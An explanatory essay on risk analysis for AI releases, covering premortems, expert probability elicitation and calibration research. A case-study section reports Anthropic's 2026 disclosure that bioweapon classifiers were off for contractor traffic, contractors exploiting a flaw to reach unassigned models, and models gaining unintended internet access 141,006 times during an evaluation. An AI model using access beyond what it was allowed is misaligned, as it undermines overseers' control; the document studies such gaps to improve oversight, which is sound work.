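The evidence for the technique is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, Klein wrote that a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington had found that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the study measured the number and type of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. The researchers asked people to explain events, and varied whether the events were in the past or the future and whether the outcome was certain. People gave more reasons when the outcome was certain, but placing it in the past made little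 difference by itself. The analyst should therefore present the release's failure as certain, and need not worry much about the imaginary date.

In a later test, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people judge a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. That is useful if they were overconfident. But a group can lose confidence without finding the failure that will happen. Klein, one of the researchers, was also the technique's main promoter.

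Finally, the analyst adds an "anything else" branch to the list of ways of failing and asks for its probability separately. If she just asks for a number, the answer will probably be too low, as it was for the car. Past surprises give the head of security testing a better starting point. Suppose the ways on the list have a combined probability of 3%, and half of the company's earlier security incidents happened in ways that nobody had listed. If serious harm followed the same pattern, the listed ways would account for only half of it, so the total probability would be 3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%.

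If the chief executive's threshold is 5%, raising the estimate from 3% to 6% is enough to change her decision. The 6% is only a rough estimate, because small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones and a young company has few of either. It is still better than 3%, because using 3% means assuming that the list is complete.

### An omission at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an issue it had missed. The company uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, where it pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers.

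The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's August risk report, that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted a weapon. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversations reached reviewers, and they could not find the gap that way.

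The gap was still open when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. In August, Anthropic wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the revision applied to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Separately, Anthropic raised its current rating for misalignment (the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

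Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during the 11 months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

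The higher rating therefore does not mean that Anthropic found an attack. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a verbal version of an "anything else" branch, to which Anthropic did not assign a number.

### Which probes could have caught it

The omission fits the definition of a missed issue well, since Anthropic changed its rating after learning of it. Probably no one person at the company could have named it. Presumably some engineers knew about the flag and other staff knew how the vendors screened contractors, but those who wrote the February report may have known neither. Asking them for five more risks would have been unlikely to reveal the issue.

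A checklist might have worked, depending on its categories. The February report is organised by threat model, meaning the type of catastrophe and how it might come about. A checklist organised that way would lead people to think about weapons and attackers, but not necessarily about contractors. For this purpose, it would be better to list every group of people who can send text to a model, since contractors would be hard to leave off, and then check which classifiers run on each group's messages.

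Anthropic already knew that exemptions mattered. In a summary of its safeguards, it explains that it gives some users models without these classifiers, but only after manually checking whether their organisation is legitimate and how they protect information. The contractors were a much larger group with the same exemption and weaker vetting.

Even then, someone might have answered, honestly but wrongly, that the classifiers ran on everything. The analyst would also have needed to test this, for example by sending a forbidden request from a contractor's account and checking whether anything blocked it.

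A premortem that began with "a terrorist has used our model to make a weapon" would probably have led people to discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. Adding "and the classifiers never went off" would have pointed them towards the right kind of failure, though that detail is easy to choose once the cause is known. thezvi makes a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document. If he heard that someone had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had literally gone around them, rather than used a jailbreak to get through them.

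The "anything else" branch would not have revealed the gap, but it could have made Anthropic less willing to call the risk "very low" based on the dangers it had listed.

Tips from outsiders and accidents at other companies seem to have exposed more missed issues than meetings have. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic had also run an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and thezvi notes that it discovered this only during a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Decision-makers can, with little effort, read about a rival's accident and ask whether it could have happened at their own company. The Next Web reports that Anthropic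 disclosed its own failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

An outside reviewer can help only with the part they review. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development, so the contractors' chats were outside its scope.

Anthropic also gave a model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report omitted or misrepresented anything the company knew. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Using a model that can search a whole codebase is a promising way to find issues that nobody involved in the decision could name. However, Anthropic already knew about the classifier gap by then, so the exercise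 does not show that a model would have found it in February. The missing logs would have made the search harder. A Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models also has a conflict of interest, which Mythos 5 noted in its output.

### When to stop

Probing could go on forever, so the analyst needs a reason to stop. The most tempting one, that the list of issues is complete, can be hard to justify. In its August argument about misalignment, Anthropic sets out eight pathways to catastrophe and claims that this threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi disagrees, arguing that the company wrote its defences with those eight pathways in mind, so having an answer to each is little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. The eight would be better evidence if they had been kept aside while the defences were being built, like a held-out test set.

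He is more open to a complete list for weapons production, where the steps and bottlenecks may be fixed. That is plausible, but a complete list of those steps would not have revealed the contractors' chats, which were a gap in the safeguards around the model.

For ways of failing, it is better for the analyst to stop looking when nothing she might plausibly find would change the choice. Suppose the chief executive's threshold is again 5%. If the listed ways of failing add up to 0.5%, the unlisted ones would have to be nine times as likely as all the listed ones together to reach the threshold. If the listed ways add up to 4%, one more threat with a 1% chance would reach it, so the analyst should keep looking. A new goal can change the threshold itself, so she should finish looking for goals before she relies on this test.

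Two independent lists also give a rough idea of how much is left. Suppose the head of security testing names 12 ways of failing and an outside tester names 10 without seeing his list, and 6 appear on both. He found 6 of her 10, so his list seems to cover about 60% of what there is to find. If 12 is 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

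Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. This calculation assumes that the second tester is no more likely to find the issues the first tester found than any others. But both testers will name the well-known attacks, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. A second list from someone who manages the contractors would be more informative than one from another security expert, even if it were shorter.

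## Turning a belief into a probability

The head of security testing has a feeling about how likely criminals are to do harm with the model. The analyst has to help him turn that feeling into a number before the chief executive can use it. She needs an unambiguous question and a way of asking it that distorts his belief as little as possible.

### The clarity test

Suppose the chief executive asks, "Is the model dangerous?" The head of security testing says yes, because criminals will try to use it. The sales director says no, because the criminals will probably fail. The two may agree on every fact and still give opposite answers.

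The clarity test catches ambiguous questions. A question passes if someone who knows every fact about the future, but cannot guess what other people mean, could answer it without asking for clarification. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, call this person a clairvoyant and give the price of wheat in 1980 as an example of a question that fails. The clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on which date and at which exchange. They suggest asking instead for the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Details are easy to miss, and strictly, even this version leaves out the kind of wheat.

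The chief executive's question takes three attempts to fix:

1. "Will criminals use the model to do serious harm?" The clairvoyant would ask how much harm is serious, and by when.
2. "Within a year of release, will criminals use the model in an attack that costs its victims at least $10 million?" The clairvoyant would ask which kind of release this means, and whether it counts if a criminal only had the model correct the spelling in a ransom note.
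3. "If the company gives every customer access on 1 April 2027, with the monitoring it now plans, will there be an attack by 31 March 2028 in which the model runs at least one of the programs used to break in, and which either costs people outside the company at least $10 million or makes a hospital turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours?"

The third version is awkward, but it passes or comes close enough. It includes the words about monitoring because the company could cut customers off if it saw early signs of trouble. If the head of security testing thinks his own later choices will affect the answer, the question has to specify which choices to assume.

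A question this precise can exclude events the chief executive would certainly care about. If criminals stole a million people's medical records but the victims lost little money, the theft would not count. She may need a second question about privacy. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to check the answer later. The clairvoyant knows whether the model ran a particular program, but the police may never find out. If the company wants to score the forecast afterwards, it should write down whose findings will decide the answer.

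### The interview

Stael von Holstein and Matheson of SRI, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, wrote their manual for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It describes an interview in five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. The method came partly from their group's consulting and partly from experiments, notably those of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who advised SRI. A typical interview lasts 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of cases, the first three stages take longer than getting the numbers.

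In the motivating stage, the analyst explains why she needs the probability and asks what the head of security testing could gain or lose from his answer. This is meant to counter motivational bias, in which people skew their answers to suit their own interests. For example, a project manager may promise high performance to keep his funding, while a sales manager may forecast low sales so that actual sales look good. The head of security testing might be tempted to give a high number to protect himself if there is an attack, or a low one to please his boss. The analyst tells him that a probability is not a promise, and that nobody can hold him responsible for what criminals decide to do.

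This talk may not achieve much. Stael von Holstein and Matheson concede that a biased answer may come from dishonesty or faulty thinking, and that you can't tell which from the answer alone. They also doubt that rewarding people for accurate probabilities would help much, because the organisation's own rewards are usually much stronger.

The analyst applies the clarity test during the structuring stage. She also asks what the head of security testing is taking for granted, because an expert may leave out events that he doesn't feel responsible for predicting, such as a war or a strike. He might be assuming, for instance, that no rival will release a more capable model that year. If such a release would change his estimate a lot, she can ask for one probability with it and another without it. She also lets him choose the units so that he can concentrate on the question instead of converting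 figures.

Conditioning draws out what the head of security testing knows before he gives a number. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people rely heavily on information about the case at hand and neglect what usually happens in similar cases. The manual suggests that this may be the most important error in intuitive judgement. Suppose the company's testers have just spent two weeks trying to make the model attack something, without success. The analyst asks him what estimate he would have given before those tests, how often criminals have misused similar products in their first year, and how well laboratory tests have predicted misuse. If the tests have predicted it badly, his estimate should move back towards the usual rate for similar products.

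She then has him imagine that the attack has happened and explain how, and afterwards imagine a year without an attack and explain why. This counters availability, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Explaining both outcomes also keeps him from basing his estimate on one well-told story. Finally, she asks for the chance of an attack in the first month as well as in the whole year. People often give similar answers for both, which means they have not thought about the time limit.

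The encoding stage produces the numbers, and in the verifying stage the analyst checks whether they are consistent and whether the expert believes them. The manual includes a sample session in which a man called Ed forecasts sales of a new product. Ed first gives a 10% chance that sales will exceed 3,000 units, and later a 5% chance that they will exceed 2,500. These answers are inconsistent, because any sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500. The interviewer points this out and asks whether Ed would prefer a bet with a 5% chance of winning or a bet on sales above 3,000. Ed chooses the 5% bet and withdraws his 10% answer.

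The check found a real contradiction. But just before offering the bet, the interviewer told Ed which of the two answers he thought was better, so we can't be sure Ed's final numbers are entirely his own, even though they are consistent.

### Wheels, bets and the order of questions

Many people struggle to say whether an event has a 20% or a 30% chance, but can easily say which of two events is more likely. The probability wheel uses such comparisons. It is a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The analyst asks the expert whether the event is more or less likely than the pointer landing on orange after a spin. The analyst enlarges the orange sector if the expert says "more" and shrinks it if the expert says "less", then asks again until the expert cannot choose. The orange share of the disk is then the expert's probability.

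The interviewer starts with a sector that is obviously too small, then tries one that is obviously too big, so that the decision-maker's first answers are easy. The wheel also keeps the other outcome in view, since enlarging the orange sector shrinks the blue one. SRI's interviewers preferred the wheel to asking for numbers directly, because many people gave numbers willingly but later had little confidence in them.

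A bet against known odds works in the same way. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the other pays if someone draws a red marble from an urn with 30 red and 70 black ones. A person who prefers the urn thinks the leader has at most a 30% chance of falling. Changing the mix of marbles until the person is indifferent gives their exact probability. For a catastrophe, it is better to leave out the prize and ask only which event is more likely, since few people like the idea of winning money when a hospital closes.

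If the question is about a quantity, such as how much money an attack would cost, the order of the questions matters because people anchor on the first number mentioned. They start from it and adjust too little. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this on people taking his courses. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had identified as Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. Two groups of about 90 people answered the questions in opposite orders. The group that started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, on average. The participants were not a random sample, but the same pattern appeared in nearly all of his ten courses.

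The analyst should ask for the extremes before the middle. An expert who names his best guess first tends to stay too close to it when he describes how far off he might be. O'Hagan first asks for the lowest and highest plausible values. He then has the expert imagine hearing a report that the true value lies just outside this range. If the expert would believe it, the range is too narrow. After this check, O'Hagan asks for the median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below, and for the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. He expects the low and high values to pull these later estimates in opposite directions, so that the effects roughly cancel. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it.

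### A draw from 1,000 tickets

The probability wheel works best for probabilities between 10% and 90%. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% sector from a 1% sector by eye, although the first risk is twice the second.

Words don't separate small probabilities well either. O'Hagan asked another group for an upper limit on how long a taxi journey that normally takes 33 minutes might take on a Friday evening. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both sets of answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 5% risk may think "very unlikely" and give the same answer they would for 1%.

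A better device lets people count, such as the urn with 1,000 balls that Stael von Holstein and Matheson mention or, for even rarer events, their chart of a million small squares. They also suggest asking for fractions, since "1 in 100" and "1 in 1,000" feel more different than 0.01 and 0.001. Comparisons with familiar rare events can help too, but only if the analyst gets the probabilities right. Their manual gives the chance of a royal flush in poker as roughly 1 in 65,000, but that is the chance of any straight flush in a five-card deal, and a royal flush is ten times rarer.

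In the invented case, the analyst describes a box of 1,000 tickets, some of them red. She asks the head of security testing which is more likely, that she draws a red ticket or that the attack in the written question happens. He picks the draw when 200 tickets are red, the attack when one is, the draw when 50 are, and the attack when five are. At ten he can't choose, so his first answer is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

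SRI's interviewers found that for rare events it is usually more effective to break the event into a chain of likelier steps, so the analyst tries this as a check. The head of security testing thinks there is an 80% chance that criminals will seriously try to use the model for a large attack during the year. If they try, he gives them a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards and the monitoring. If they get past, he thinks there is a 5% chance that the damage will be as great as the question requires. The probability of all three is

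0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01

This agrees with the tickets, but the chain covers only the ways of failing that the company listed. If we allow for unlisted ways as before, assuming they account for half of the risk, the probability is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The head of security testing admits he was picturing only the listed attacks when he chose between the tickets. The analyst puts 20 red tickets in the box and asks again. This time the head of testing can't choose, and he settles on 2%.

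His earlier range of 3% to 6% was for "serious harm", which he had taken to include smaller break-ins. The chief executive had the same vague phrase in mind when she said how bad the worst outcome would be, so her threshold no longer matches his number. The analyst will have to ask her again with the new wording.

The 2% is still uncertain. It would double if the last step had a 10% chance instead of 5%, and the head of security testing has little experience of attacks that large. But the chain lets the chief executive see which step's estimate is weakest and ask someone who knows more about it.

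### Asking several experts

With more than one expert, the analyst has to decide how much they may influence each other. Discussion lets them share what they know, but it also lets a loud or senior person dominate. The main group protocols handle this differently:

| Protocol | What experts see of each other's answers | When they may revise | How the group gets one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework) | The first answers, followed by a discussion, usually face to face | In a second round, which they do together | They agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe |
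| Probabilistic Delphi | Anonymous feedback, sometimes with reasons, but no meeting | After each round of feedback | The analyst applies a formula, often an equal-weight average |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | The first answers without names, followed by a discussion | Once, individually, after the discussion | The analyst applies a formula, with equal or unequal weights |

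In all three protocols, the experts first answer on their own. Cooke's method, another well-known protocol, needs no discussion and gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from medicine. In a SHELF study, clinicians estimated how long patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would survive after a new therapy. They saw each other's estimates without names, discussed them and agreed on a joint answer. In a Delphi study, three melanoma experts saw each other's anonymous judgements and reasons and revised their own, and the researchers then averaged the results. In an IDEA study on hospital admissions for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, the experts held an online discussion and then answered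 again individually, and the researchers averaged their answers.

In SHELF, experts try to agree on what an impartial observer would think, which avoids a problem with averaging their answers. If one expert says 2% and another says 10%, the average is 6%, which neither of them believes. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, thinks a probability should be somebody's belief, even if that person is imaginary. He reports that his experts have never failed to agree on what the observer would think. That may be because the idea works well, or because people at the end of a long meeting agree in order to finish.

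In O'Hagan's own example, five experts estimated in 2014 how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance to an increase of more than 4%, although only one of them had put the chance below 25% beforehand. O'Hagan says he questioned this and the experts had their reasons, but nobody wrote the reasons down. He admits that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the result is fully defensible.

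Nobody knows which protocol gives the most accurate probabilities. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign many experts to different protocols and ask them questions in their own field whose answers later became known. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that almost all the choices an analyst has to make lack empirical evidence. Stael von Holstein and Matheson recommended discussion over anonymous feedback because people in their seminars felt they gained more from it, but that doesn't show that discussion made them more accurate.

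IDEA looks sensible for the invented company. The head of security testing and an outside tester know different things, so they should talk. But a junior engineer is unlikely to contradict the head of security testing in front of the chief executive, so a private second answer gives the engineer a chance to disagree.

### When it is worth the trouble

This process takes time. In O'Hagan's workshop, training and a review of the evidence took the whole morning, and the experts did not start on the question about the over-85s until 14:15. A company in a hurry may still see the process as quicker than more testing.

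Morgan (2014) argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy, and that it should build on the best research available. He considers it worth doing only if that research will not tell people enough in time for the decision. If two more weeks of testing would show whether criminals can get past the safeguards, the company should run the tests before it asks anyone to guess. It should use elicitation for questions the tests cannot settle in time, such as how many criminals will try.

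Morgan also points out that on some topics, no expert's knowledge gives them a basis for prediction. This limit is harder to apply, because a person can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it. The head of security testing knows how people break into computers, but he may have no more idea than anyone else what criminals will want in ten years. If so, a careful interview would make his guess look more credible without making it more accurate.

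None of this is a reason for the company to use words instead of numbers. Morgan considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate on their own. For example, when Anthropic changed a risk rating from "very low" to "low", outsiders could tell that the rated risk had risen but not by how much.

### Whose probability should count

According to Stael von Holstein and Matheson, a decision analysis has to rest on the decision-maker's own beliefs, even if she takes some of them from an expert. French (2024), in *Whose Judgement?*, argues that whose judgements to use may differ between a statistical study, a risk assessment and a decision analysis, so an analyst cannot simply apply the practice of one to another.

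The manual's sample session shows how responsibility for a forecast can become unclear. At the end, Ed asks the interviewer to get his boss's forecast too, because the boss is the one who has to commit to the project. The interviewer replies that the boss plans to base his forecast almost entirely on Ed's.

The problem is hardest when experts disagree. In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser, drawing on journalists' accounts, describe a meeting that March. The CIA team's leader was as much as 95% sure that bin Laden was there. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, but a few were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that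 the odds were about 50/50. According to a radio programme published by WUSF (2014), he told a television interviewer after the raid that it had been "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that the confusion was avoidable. Suppose you hear 40% from one adviser and 80% from another, and have no reason to trust either more. This is like choosing blindly between two urns, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. Your chance of drawing red is

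½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

They therefore argue that when choosing what to do, you should act as if the probability were 60%. They would give the president this single number and tell him how much it might change if he waited for more intelligence.

The average is right if the advisers are judging the same evidence and you can't tell who is judging it better, but not if each has separate evidence. Suppose you start at 50%, and two advisers with unrelated sources each have enough evidence alone to raise that to 80%. Each source multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise them from 1:1 to 16:1, which is a probability of about 94%. Before averaging, the analyst has to ask what evidence each adviser has seen. The president's advisers probably had much the same evidence, so the average seems reasonable for them.

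By that standard, 50/50 was too low. The five figures that Friedman and Zeckhauser report average 61%, and weighting them by how many people gave each one would raise this, since most people were near 80%. Obama may have had good reasons to discount the confident analysts. But people also tend to start at 50/50 when a question has only two possible answers, and Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that people often adjust too little from there. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show which probability was right, because a single success is compatible with 55%, 80% or 95%.

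Much of the disagreement may not have mattered to the decision. Obama approved the raid believing the odds were about even, so he would presumably also have approved it at 80% or 95%. The estimates of 30% and 40% were the ones worth arguing about, because only those might have stopped him. An analyst could have asked him how low the probability would have to be for him to call off the raid, and then had the most doubtful advisers explain what they thought the others were missing.

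A decision-maker who departs from her experts' numbers should have a reason that they can dispute. This matters especially for the invented company's chief executive, who would welcome a lower number because she has already told investors that the model is coming. The head of security testing has all the evidence she has, so she adopts his estimate of 2%.

The analyst records the number with his name, the date, the exact question and the chain of steps behind it. She also notes what the 2% leaves out, including stolen medical records and the chance that the monitoring will not work as planned. French insists that the people who own a problem should know about all the uncertainties that remain after an analysis, including those nobody has quantified. In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025) he says he would dearly like probability to cover every kind of uncertainty, but after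 fifty years of using it he no longer thinks it can.

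## What calibration is and how well decision-makers achieve it

The head of security testing has put the chance of a serious attack at 2%, and the chief executive has adopted his number. It would help her to know whether events he calls 2% likely happen about 2% of the time. Nobody can judge this from one event, so researchers who study calibration collect many probability estimates and compare them with what happened.

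### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Suppose the invented company receives 100 reports of suspicious activity in a year. Before anyone investigates, three employees each estimate the probability that a report describes a real attack. Investigators later find that 20 of the reports describe real attacks.

Asha knows that a fifth of last year's reports were real, so she says 20% for every report. Ben says 80% for 20 of the reports, 16 of which turn out to be real, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 are real. Chloe sorts the reports as Ben does but is more confident, so she says 100% where he says 80%, and 0% where he says 5%.

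Asha and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Asha has only stated the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If the investigators have time for only 20 reports, her answers don't help them choose which ones to investigate, while Ben's do because he gave high probabilities mostly to real attacks. Researchers call this ability to tell cases apart resolution, or discrimination.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that splits the score into parts:

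Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For the rest, group the forecasts by their stated probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual frequency and the base rate, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's actual frequency and its stated probability. Larger groups count for more. Ben's resolution is

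0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.20)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Chloe | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Chloe's score is only 0.01 worse than Ben's, although she gave four real attacks a 0% chance. The Brier score penalizes errors at small probabilities only lightly. Someone who says 1% for events that happen 3% of the time scores, on average, only 0.02², or 0.0004, worse per forecast than someone who says 3%. A threefold error about a catastrophe could easily change a release decision, so a good Brier score is not much reassurance.

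A safety officer who says 2% before every release might be as well calibrated as Asha, but the chief executive would not learn whether this model is more dangerous than the last one. *Metacognition about the past and future* describes the same pattern in people predicting their own success at a task. Someone who always predicts their average success rate can be well calibrated, but their predictions don't show which attempts will succeed.

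### National security officials

Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote the analysis of the bin Laden estimates, has since gathered the largest public collection of probability estimates from national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. About three-quarters were military personnel and the rest were civilians. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results don't just reflect the officials who were most interested.

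Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, for a total of 63,130 assessments. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for statements the officials rated at 95%.

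The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence worsened their scores roughly as much as that knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

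The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were asked about was true. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. An analyst who asks how likely a release is to go well may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks how likely it is to go badly. An analyst can ask both questions, at different points in the interview, with little extra effort.

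Friedman also tested a brief form of training. He showed 689 randomly chosen officials a description and graph of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took an average of two minutes to read. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the material. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always says 50%.

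The survey has an important limit because it measures quick answers, whereas an official making a real decision would have more time and could consult colleagues and documents. Friedman accepts this, but argues that first impressions influence later analysis and that officials often have to decide quickly. Both points are plausible, but the survey can't show how much of the overconfidence would remain in a careful interview.

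The choice of questions may matter too, since people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Friedman found much the same pattern in virtually every subset of his questions, so a few trick questions can't explain it. But his questions as a whole may have been harder than the ones officials usually face.

### Executives and project leaders

Company executives do no better on a subject close to their own work. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys that asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

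If executives are well calibrated, the actual return should fall between their low and high forecasts 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80% of actual one-year returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. All the executives in each survey were predicting the same return, and there were only 40 surveys, so a single crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong. But crashes are not the whole explanation, because even in the calmest quarters the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. The response rate was also low, usually 5% to 8% of the people invited.

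Experience corrected the problem only slowly. According to Benefits Canada, a pensions magazine, a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues found that executives whose range missed the actual return widened their next range by about 7.5 percentage points on average. They would have had to widen it by another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even the executives who had been forecasting longest did not become well calibrated.

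Unlike the finance chiefs who forecast the share index, the chief executive is also judging her own project. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* offers a closer comparison. Scientists leading clinical trials gave their own trials, on average, a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% of the trials did. Their average Brier score for these forecasts was 0.52 (lower is better), while someone who gave the base rate every time would have scored 0.14.

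The same scientists had some idea which trials would achieve their main scientific goal, but their Brier score was again no better than if they had forecast the base rate for every trial. A chief executive might similarly judge correctly which of two models is more dangerous, yet be far too optimistic about both.

### Analysts who were too cautious

Overconfidence is not universal. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities at the time, such as a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Subject experts later established what had happened.

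About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits up as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.016 (miscalibration)

The resolution of the analysts' forecasts was about three-quarters of the uncertainty, which is very good. The analysts were also fairly well calibrated, and their errors were mostly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on forecasts that were hard or important to policy makers.

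Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. They also left out some forecasts that used words such as "could" with no number. Vague forecasts are hard to get wrong, so excluding them might have made the unit's record look better or worse. When the researchers reran the calculation with neutral values for the missing cases, the Brier score rose to no more than 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they examined 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

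Other intelligence units have done less well. Friedman cites one study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts that were poorly calibrated overall.

Several differences between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials might explain the gap. The analysts wrote reports for senior readers on subjects they followed for a living, and forecasting was central to their job. They also did not make the decisions that depended on their forecasts, so they had less reason than a chief executive to want a particular answer. Nobody has tested which difference matters most, but together they suggest that the chief executive should get her probabilities from people who forecast regularly and have no stake in the launch.

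Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by making them more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. It also changed every 10% to 0%, which may improve an average over ordinary political events but would be reckless with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

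### What calibration training changes

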